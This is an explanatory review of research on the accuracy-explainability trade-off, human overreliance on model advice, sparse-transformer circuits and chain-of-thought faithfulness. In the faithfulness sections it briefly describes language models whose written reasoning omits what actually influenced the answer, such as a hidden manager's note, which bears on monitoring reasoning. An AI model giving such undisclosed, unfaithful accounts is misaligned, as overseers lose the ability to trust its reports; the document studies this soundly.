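# Model capability, explainability and human overreliance

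## What do capability, explainability and overreliance mean?

Banks, hospitals and public agencies often use machine-learning models to recommend decisions but leave the final decision to a person. Researchers study how good the recommendations are, what reasons anyone can give for them, and whether the person notices the bad ones. Much of this research responds to a worry that as models take on harder tasks and make fewer mistakes, their outputs become harder to explain and people stop checking them.

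Suppose a model trained on a bank's past loans recommends refusing an application, and a loan officer must accept the recommendation or overrule it. Her screen may show only the word "refuse". It may also show a probability that the applicant will default, a ranking of the factors that counted against the application, or a paragraph of reasons. When she decides, she cannot know whether the applicant would repay, and if she refuses the loan, she will never find out.

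### Models and their explanations

Capability is how well a model performs on a task or range of tasks. Researchers usually measure it by accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, or by a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. One number may be enough for the loan model. A language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, does many tasks, so a good average score can hide poor performance on some of them.

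A model's confidence is calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration, and a mediocre model can still be well calibrated.

Explainability is the extent to which a person can be given true and understandable reasons for a model's output. The literature has no agreed definition. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. It notes that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) offers a more testable definition, in which a model is explainable to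 the extent that someone can accurately predict and understand its output. Experimenters can at least measure how well people predict the output, and a person might pass such a test without knowing how the model works internally. On any of these definitions, explainability is a matter of degree and depends on the audience, since an explanation that satisfies a bank's auditors may be useless to a loan applicant.

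An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. Examples include a points score and a short decision tree ("if income is below this level and there is a missed payment, refuse"). Bell and colleagues note that a tree grows more complex with its depth and that people understand complex models less well, though practitioners tend to count all decision trees as interpretable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or branching points, and by that standard a tree with two hundred branches is too complex to be interpretable.

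A black-box model is one whose working a person cannot follow directly. It may be too complex, like a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of calculation with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers that interact. Or it may be secret, as when a vendor refuses to disclose a short, simple formula. Disclosure would end the secrecy but would not make a model any less complex.

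People who use black-box models usually fall back on post hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains an output after the model has produced it.

- Feature scores say how much each input contributed. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, so that an insurer might tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium and vehicle type 30%. LIME alters the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the black box's behaviour around that one case.
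- Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, which some methods find by covering up one patch at a time.
- Counterfactuals give the smallest change to the input that would have changed the result: an applicant whom the bank refused at an income of £30,000 would have received the loan at £45,000.

A language model can also give the user a written explanation, which states reasons for its answer in ordinary language. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a general-purpose system that works this way a reasoning system. A written explanation and a chain of thought can look alike on the screen, but the steps of a chain of thought come before the answer and may help to produce it, whereas a model can write an explanation after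 the answer is fixed.

Either kind of text can be convincing and false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is whether it reports what produced the output. They describe a system in which an extra component learns from examples of explanatory text to write a justification for each decision. Training rewards the component for producing text that resembles the examples, whether or not that text reflects how the model decided. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

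The loan officer could be in the same position. Suppose the model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation gives a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason for refusal. The ratio is in fact high and is a sensible reason to refuse. She checks it, finds it correct and agrees, but she can't tell from anything on her screen that the model relied on the postcode.

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can directly read a complex model's decision process and compare it with the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility (2024)* found no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* still treats testing it as an open problem, with researchers using indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task or model.

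Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A faithful explanation of a bad decision gives the bad reasons behind it, and may be valuable because it does. Conversely, a valid proof establishes a mathematical result even if the model reached that result in some other way.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

Whatever the officer sees, the model's recommendation is right or wrong, and she accepts or rejects it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines appropriate reliance as accepting a right recommendation or correcting a wrong one, underreliance as rejecting a right one, and overreliance as accepting a wrong one. The paper describes overreliance as the more frequent error in experiments.

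*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts code with a security hole in it despite having the expertise to do otherwise. A common explanation for overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead explain overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Underreliance has its own causes, such as a user's lasting distrust after the machine makes an error.

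Reliance is something a person does, while trust is an attitude towards a system. An officer with forty applications to clear by five o'clock may follow a model she distrusts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)*, participants who had received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Show me the evidence (2026)*, a study of fact-checking with AI support, found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's advice. The correlations it reports within the separate explanation groups are negative, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled figure and is another reason not to use either trust or reliance as a measure of the other.

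A questionnaire cannot measure overreliance. Even if trust and behaviour matched perfectly, a trust score would not show whether the model was right when people followed it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a model appropriately. To measure this, an experimenter needs cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong.

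### How accurate is a person with a model?

Two rates summarise what happens in such an experiment. The agreement rate, *g*, is the share of cases in which the person accepts the model's answer when the model is right. The error recovery rate, *r*, is the share of cases in which the person reaches the right answer when the model is wrong. If *a* is the model's own accuracy, then

**team accuracy = a·g + (1 − a)·r**

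The formula just adds up two kinds of cases. In a fraction *a* of cases the model is right, and the final decision is right if the person follows it. In the remaining 1 − *a* the model is wrong, and the final decision is right only if the person recovers from the model's error.

Suppose the loan model is right 80% of the time, the officer accepts 90% of its right answers, and she recovers from 30% of its wrong ones. Then *a* = 0.80, *g* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.30, and team accuracy is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. The officer with the model does worse than the model alone. Over 1,000 applications the outcomes look like this:

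| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (800) | 720 correct decisions | 80 cases of underreliance |
| Model wrong (200) | 140 cases of overreliance | 60 errors recovered |

She corrects 60 wrong decisions and spoils 80 right ones. To match the model, she would have to correct as many as she spoils, which here means raising *r* to 0.40. The *r* she needs rises steeply with the model's accuracy. If *a* were 0.95 and she still rejected a tenth of the right answers, the team would reach only 0.905 even if she corrected every error.

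Real participants can fall short by more than this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and fixed the AI's accuracy on them at 60%. The 20 participants who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.485, which matches the observed accuracy of 48.5%. These participants would have done better by accepting every answer. The group was small, and because the researchers set the 60% themselves, it doesn't measure how well the AI does on the LSAT in general.

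How often people follow an AI's advice overall doesn't show whether they reject its right answers or its wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making (2022)* gives an example in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Joint accuracy is 100% if they reject only the wrong answers and correct them, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

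The formula counts all mistakes equally, though a bank may lose far more by making a bad loan than by refusing a good one. A team that does worse than the model alone may also still do much better than the person would unaided, so a bank should compare the team with both.

*g* and *r* also don't measure the model's influence, because an officer who would have refused the applicant anyway still counts as accepting the model's refusal. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) analyses reliance only where the first answer differs from the advice, since in the other cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgement.

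In the loan example, rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right answer because there are only two options. With more than two, a person can reject a wrong answer and still be wrong. An LSAT question has five options. If the model picks A and the right answer is C, a participant who rejects A may well choose D, which avoids overreliance but is not a recovery. So a low *r* can mean that people accept the model's errors, or that they spot the errors but cannot solve the problem themselves. A warning that makes people more suspicious would help only with the first problem. In the LSAT part of the experiment by Bo and colleagues, where the advice was right half the time, participants who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would have reached only 62.1% accuracy, because in the remaining cases both were wrong. Their actual accuracy with advice was 46.1%.

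Researchers can study three links between these quantities. The first is whether a model that performs better must also be harder to explain. The second is how capability affects reliance. A better model raises *a*, but if people check less because errors have become rare, *r* may fall, making them more likely to accept the errors that remain. The third is how explanations affect reliance. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing raises *g* and lowers *r*. Explanations help people catch mistakes only if they are less persuasive when the model is wrong.

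## Must a more accurate predictive model be harder to explain?

Many people who build models to classify or score cases believe that more accurate models are harder to explain. On this view, a score that adds up points for a few factors is easy to follow but misses patterns that a larger model would find, so a bank that wants fewer bad loans must accept a model that nobody can follow.

People who believe that more accurate models are harder to explain usually cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. His main example was the decision tree. A single tree is easy to read but predicts only moderately well. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees grown on varied samples of the data. It predicts much better, but nobody can read hundreds of trees at once.

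The idea later spread as a chart with accuracy on one axis, explainability on the other and types of model placed along a falling curve. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that a well-known version, published by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2016, was not based on data and has no units on either axis. The curve is still in use. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) drew one for finance in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, based on their reading of the literature, though they think a two-way trade-off describes what banks face too narrowly.

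In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to explain. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and missed payments. On such data, Rudin argues, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) or a short list of rules often does about as well as a random forest or a neural network, if the data is well prepared.

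Rudin cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models turned out to predict just as well. Rudin also describes working on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The researchers gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and refitting the models. Their most accurate models used only a few meaningful features. If a readable model helps analysts find errors in this way, explainability can raise accuracy.

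Rudin's best-known example provides little evidence about complex models learned from data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. But COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula was no better than a public one. Using so many factors does make data entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

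### Many models that are almost equally accurate

Rudin's explanation for why simple models do so well starts from another observation in Breiman's 2001 paper. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) recounts how Breiman noticed that a finite dataset rarely has one best model, because many different models describe it about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

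Let *L(f)* be the loss of a model *f*, for instance the share of past cases it gets wrong, and let *f\** be the model with the lowest loss of all those under consideration. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* for which

**L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε**

where ε is a small extra loss that the user will tolerate. Suppose the bank's best model gets 20% of past loans wrong and the bank would accept one percentage point more. Then ε is 0.01, and the set contains every model with an error of 21% or less, whatever its form.

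In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) uses the Rashomon set, the models whose loss is within ε of the lowest, to state when a trade-off exists. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot have a lower loss on the same data than the best model overall, though its loss may be within ε of that model's. Accuracy and interpretability conflict only if the Rashomon set contains no interpretable model.

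A larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. As a rough illustration, suppose 5,000 simple models were drawn at random from all possible models. If one model in a thousand belongs to the Rashomon set, the chance that at least one of the simple models belongs to it is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. If only one in a million belongs, the chance is about 0.5%.

In practice, simple models resemble one another rather than being random draws, and on some problems all of them may be far from accurate. Semenova and colleagues therefore assume that the simpler class of models can closely approximate models in the larger class. If every complex model has a simple one near it, and the Rashomon set is wide enough, some simple model must fall inside. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because a large set of accurate models doesn't help if no simple model is close to any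 of them.

Noise in the outcomes is one reason to expect a large set of good models. Two loan applicants may have the same income, debts and payment history, and one may lose her job a year later and default. No model can use the bank's data to tell them apart. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes how such noise leads towards simple models, drawing on *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of data to the next. A very flexible class of models then tends to fit random patterns in its sample and does worse on new cases, so an analyst who tests models on held-out data will choose a simpler class. Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. This can happen even when the process that produced the data was complicated.

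The measurements fit this account, at least within families of fairly simple models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* reports that on 19 datasets the share of near-best models fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex. Semenova and colleagues tested decision trees of increasing depth and polynomial models of increasing degree on 52 datasets. In all 52, the lowest achievable error fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of near-best models began to shrink. Beyond that point, extra complexity barely improved accuracy on the training data.

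A bank can use this result without computing a Rashomon set by fitting several standard algorithms to its loan data and comparing their scores. If a random forest, a neural network and a logistic regression score about the same without overfitting, the set is probably large, and a search for an accurate simple model is likely to succeed.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that Rudin gives no rigorous argument that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. They are right that nobody has shown this for every domain, and Rudin claims only that it probably holds often. The choice of ε also matters, because a loss of one percentage point in accuracy could mean 10,000 more wrong decisions over a million loan applications.

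Finding the simple model is a separate problem. Rudin's method searches for the model that minimises the share of errors plus λ times the model's size, where λ is the penalty for each extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the model includes a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be extremely slow in the worst case, although the algorithm that produced the three-rule model solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Older methods that add one branch at a time are faster, but Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would do.

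Crook and colleagues treat development time as a third quantity in the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A team with a week may have to choose between the two, but with a year it may be able to improve both. They add that a fair comparison would also give researchers a year to work out how the black box operates. The twenty finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed in 2025 also treated cost and speed as limits on what they could use.

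### How often a simple model matches a complex one

The theory doesn't settle how often the gap is small in practice. In INSEAD's *Does Making AI More Accurate Make It Harder to Understand?*, Evgeniou, Candelon and Martens compared models on nearly 100 datasets and report that a simple model could replace a black box without any loss of accuracy on almost 70% of them. The detailed results behind that figure, however, weigh against simple models.

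Those results cover 90 datasets, all tables with a yes-or-no outcome. The simple models were decision trees with at most seven end points, rule lists with at most seven rules and logistic regressions with at most seven coefficients. The researchers compared them with random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between classes) and very large versions of the simple models. They scored each model on data held back from training, mainly by the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. The best complex model beat the best simple one on 68.89% of the datasets, and the best simple model did at least as well on the other 31% or so.

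The summary's figure could be right if it counts small losses as no loss, but the article gives no such threshold and may have reversed the result. Most of the gaps were small, though the complex model was far ahead on a few datasets and the simple model was far ahead on a few others. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular case, and a bank has to measure the gap on its own loans.

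Complex models tended to gain more where a straight boundary could not separate the two classes, and less where much of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second finding is consistent with the argument about noise. But a regression on 90 datasets is weak evidence for the effect of any single property of the data.

Interactions between features are probably the main reason a small model is less accurate than a larger one. If ten factors each add to or subtract from the risk independently, a points score with ten lines can represent them all. But if the effect of each factor depends on all the others, the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no factor. Three such factors can require a tree with eight end points, which is over the limit of seven, and ten can require 1,024. People can't take in more rules just because a task is harder, so on some tasks an accurate tree has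 to be too large to follow.

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) describes a commercial case of this kind, comparing a black-box policy for deciding which customers get a promotion with the best policy that the firm could explain to them. The explainable policy captured fewer of the differences between customers than the best black box, which used deep neural networks, though it did not consistently offer promotions to too many or too few people.

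Training the small model on the black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes can narrow the gap. In the 90-dataset comparison, this improved accuracy slightly on average, with the gains coming from datasets where the black box had been more accurate. The black box may smooth out some of the noise in the original outcomes. The bank would then use the small model to make decisions, so the model's rules would be the real reasons for each refusal.

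The choice of simple model also affects the result. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, two methods usually performed best: the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results together, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, no method consistently performed best. An analyst who finds one decision tree inaccurate has therefore not shown that interpretable models fail on that problem.

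Billa and colleagues did not include black-box models, so their study does not measure the accuracy gap. The 90-dataset comparison did include them, but not gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, or newer neural networks pretrained on many tables. If those models are more accurate than random forests, the gap could now be larger than that comparison found.

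### Do people understand simple models better?

All of these comparisons assume that a small tree or a linear formula is explainable. Bell and colleagues tested this assumption with people.

They chose two public-policy tasks. The first was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. For each task, the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education or real estate. Every participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP feature scores. All participants also saw a general ranking of the features by importance. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house,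 said which feature they thought mattered most to the model overall, and rated how well they understood the system.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference, on average, between interpretable and black-box models on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the feature at its root or at one of its end points as the most important, contrary to the instructions. In the education study, people predicted the output best when they saw a black box without SHAP scores. The researchers suggest that extra information overloaded some participants.

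The accuracy results depended on the measure. On overall accuracy, the best black box scored 0.89 and the best interpretable model 0.88 in both tasks. But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they cared most about the share of houses at the top of the list that really were expensive. The best black box scored 0.85 on that measure and the best interpretable model 0.78, so the black box would find seven more expensive houses in every hundred inspections. On the student task, both scored 0.77. The student dataset included absences and failures from the year the models were predicting, which made the task easier for every model.

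Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box can be both the most accurate and the most explainable option, but their data do not quite support this. The model with the seven-point lead was a set of boosted trees, while participants saw a random forest that scored 0.78 on the house task, the same as the decision tree, so the study did not test whether people could understand the more accurate model. Each participant also made only one prediction per model, and finding no difference does not prove there is none. The wording of the question about the most important feature confused some participants because they saw an individual case but had to answer about the model as a whole.

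The experiment shows that a model's type does not reliably predict how well people will understand it. The linear regression was among the best models when people had to name the most important feature, but it did relatively badly when they had to predict an output, so a ranking of models by explainability would depend on which task people were given.

Philosophers have made this point more generally. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that it isn't clear what interpretability is, and turns to simple models to find out. Fazelpour adds that people want interpretability for different purposes, such as safety, trust or fair procedure. Even machine-learning researchers call quite different things interpretable. Billa and colleagues list decision trees because a person can work through them from start to finish, linear models because each part has its own meaning, and nearest-neighbour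 methods, which classify a case by the most similar past cases, because the procedure is easy to state. They decided they could not objectively compare interpretability across these types, and ranked the methods by performance instead.

*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) observes that a linear model with many features can also become a black box. A chart that gives "linear models" one position on an explainability axis treats a formula with five terms and a formula with five thousand as equally easy to follow. The smooth curve could then result from how someone placed the models on that axis, even if the accuracy figures were sound.

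Fazelpour also separates a model's accuracy from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, and argues that giving up some of one model property can serve both of the values at stake. In the loan example, the officer and the model together reached 78% accuracy. Suppose a simpler model is right 79% of the time, one point less than the original, and the officer still accepts 90% of its right answers but can follow it well enough to recover from 40% of its errors instead of 30%. Team accuracy then rises to 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.40, or 79.5%. Only experiments can settle whether people do catch more errors with a simpler model.

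### Images, language and other raw data

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables because someone has already chosen meaningful columns. A photograph consists of millions of pixel values, and no single pixel means anything on its own. A rule such as "if pixel 40,312 is dark, predict a tumour" would be short but useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images, and that limiting a model to a few inputs makes no sense when the inputs are pixels.

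The Rashomon argument doesn't fill this gap, because there may be very many accurate neural networks for recognising birds and still no short list of rules over pixels that is as accurate. The argument from noise is also weaker here. Two loan applicants with the same record can have different futures, but people can usually agree on what a clear photograph shows, so there may be little noise to limit how well complex models perform.

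Crook and colleagues take the history of machine learning as evidence that simple models cannot capture the necessary patterns in domains such as images and language. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for these domains, but networks that learned their own features from data then performed far better. People easily recognise faces and understand sentences, but they can't describe how they do it in terms of pixels or fragments of words. This record makes Rudin's results on tabular data weak grounds for expecting a simple model to work there, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

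Rudin responds by changing what counts as interpretable. In one design, a neural network learns typical parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by adding up how closely the photograph's parts resemble these prototypes. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as the black-box networks it was built from. The comparisons it shows are part of its calculation, so they are more faithful than a heatmap made afterwards. A birdwatcher can see that the model matched two throats and judge whether the match is sensible, but a neural network still computes the resemblance, so the birdwatcher can't follow why it scored them as similar.

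## Do more capable neural networks become harder to explain?

A bank that distrusts a black-box credit model can replace it with a points score and measure how much accuracy it loses. Language models have no such simple substitute, because nobody has found a short list of rules that can draft a contract or fix a computer program. Researchers therefore look for explanations in the network's internal calculations and in the reasons it writes. Growing capability affects these two kinds of explanation differently.

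### Inside the network

A language model is usually a transformer, a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its weights sets how strongly one component affects another. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight, but individual weights are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron is involved in representing several. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which algorithms a network has learned.

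In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers to be easier to interpret, rather than trying to interpret models that were already trained. They trained the transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across the network.

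To measure how interpretable the result was, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they deleted as many components as they could, by freezing each one at its average value, while keeping the error on the task below a fixed level. The remaining components formed a circuit. The researchers counted its edges, the nonzero weights connecting those components, because a circuit with fewer edges gives a person less to follow.

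The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code about equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

One of these circuits closes quotation marks. A Python programmer can open a piece of text with a single or a double mark and must close it with the same kind, so the model has to predict the matching one. The circuit has 12 components and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

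1. An early layer sets two neurons when it processes the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind it was.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal to the end of the text. A positive value there makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

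This explanation is complete, at least for the examples in the task. The model still did the task when the researchers froze everything outside a circuit, and its performance dropped sharply when they removed only the circuit.

Researchers can also use an explanation of this kind to predict mistakes. Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and uses a high average as the sign of a list inside a list. In a very long list the average falls, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake.

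#### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicts code in general. When they kept a model's total size fixed and allowed fewer nonzero weights, its circuits shrank and its predictions got worse. People assume the same kind of trade-off for simple predictive models, but this study measured both circuit size and prediction quality.

Larger models, however, improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability across its whole range. In these experiments, a model with more weights in total but the same number of nonzero ones predicted better and had smaller circuits, so a more capable model could also be easier to explain. The same number of connections could be spread over a larger network, so fewer of them had to share a neuron.

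Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large open models now have hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights).

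Human labour also limits how much of a network can be explained. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about one researcher-day each. At that rate, one person would need about 40 years to explain 10,000 behaviours as simple as closing a quotation mark. The bracket circuit was also messier than the short account above suggests. Its main parts had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out further parts with another 1,217.

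Automation may reduce the labour of explaining networks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when individual weights matter. A description counted only if it also held on text the language model had not seen. In OpenAI's sparse model, about 15% of the nonzero weights passed. When a sparse and a dense model had the same design and training text, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps, but even in OpenAI's model, the best case, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no short description that held up.

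#### Models in ordinary use

Almost all language models in use are dense, and explanations of them are less complete than explanations of sparse models. Gao and colleagues describe earlier methods that needed circuits of thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a dense model's behaviour. Other methods have produced readable diagrams for commercial models, but these diagrams leave parts of the calculation unexplained.

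Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt to use a sparse model to help understand a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match the calculations of an existing dense model, and trained a translation between the two models' internal signals at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This suggests that the two models represent some things in similar ways, but the evidence covers only two very simple behaviours in a small model.

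In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that understanding of models has lagged behind their capabilities. They call this the "interpretability gap" and warn that it may widen as models grow. They report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract interpretable features, such as a signal for a particular topic, from models with billions of parameters. But a list of features doesn't explain how a model combines them to reach an answer. They leave open whether today's methods are good enough to catch the failures that matter most for safety.

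Barez and colleagues describe this gap but do not measure it. It could widen because a given behaviour might need more explanation in a larger model, or because a larger model might have more behaviours, including more complicated ones. The OpenAI experiments are evidence against the first reason, at least for sparse models and simple tasks. The second is much harder to dismiss, and Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

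### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Most users will never look at a circuit. They read what the model writes, which is far easier to follow but may not be faithful. For a chain of thought, two parts of faithfulness need separate tests. These are dependence, meaning the answer would change if the written steps changed, and disclosure, meaning the steps mention whatever influenced the answer.

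Suppose a language model assessing a loan application writes that the applicant earns £30,000 and owes £15,000, that her debts are therefore 50% of her income, that this exceeds a limit of 40%, and that the bank should refuse. If someone changes the debts in these written steps to £6,000 and the model then approves the loan, its answer depends on the steps. But suppose the prompt also contained a note that the branch manager expected a refusal, and the model would have applied a limit of 55% without that note. A reader could not learn this from the steps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, that evidence for one property of written reasoning does not establish another.

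*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut its reasoning short and asked for an answer, and in another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. One question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model first multiplied the two figures and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

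The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

The researchers then used a simpler measure to compare models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They checked how often each model gave the same answer with and without written steps. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the answer changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a model less capable than the best available.

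#### Accuracy can look like unfaithfulness

That conclusion relies on treating an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On the easiest science questions, the large model was right 96% of the time both with and without written steps. Two sets of answers that are each 96% correct must agree on at least 92% of the questions, since the mistakes can cover at most 8%. Such a model will therefore seem to ignore its reasoning on this measure, whatever it writes. Its written steps could still be faithful, just as a person who can add 7 and 5 at once may still give an honest account of how to do it.

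Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other families of models. They noticed that the measure is also flawed for weak models, which often favour one option, such as A, whatever the question, so their answers stay the same for reasons unrelated to their reasoning. To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled.

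After the correction, the weakest models no longer looked especially unfaithful. The corrected measure also followed accuracy closely, and the two shared 74% of their variation, up from 2.5% before the correction. In the Llama 2 family, larger models still depended less on their reasoning steps, with or without the correction. Bentham and colleagues accept that pattern but reject the inference that a more accurate model must give less faithful reasons. The measure may largely show which questions a model can answer without reasoning steps.

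#### Tasks that need written steps

A better test needs a task that models can't do without writing out the steps, and a known correct answer for each step. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a puzzle that meets both requirements. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model must track the letters through 2 to 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one.

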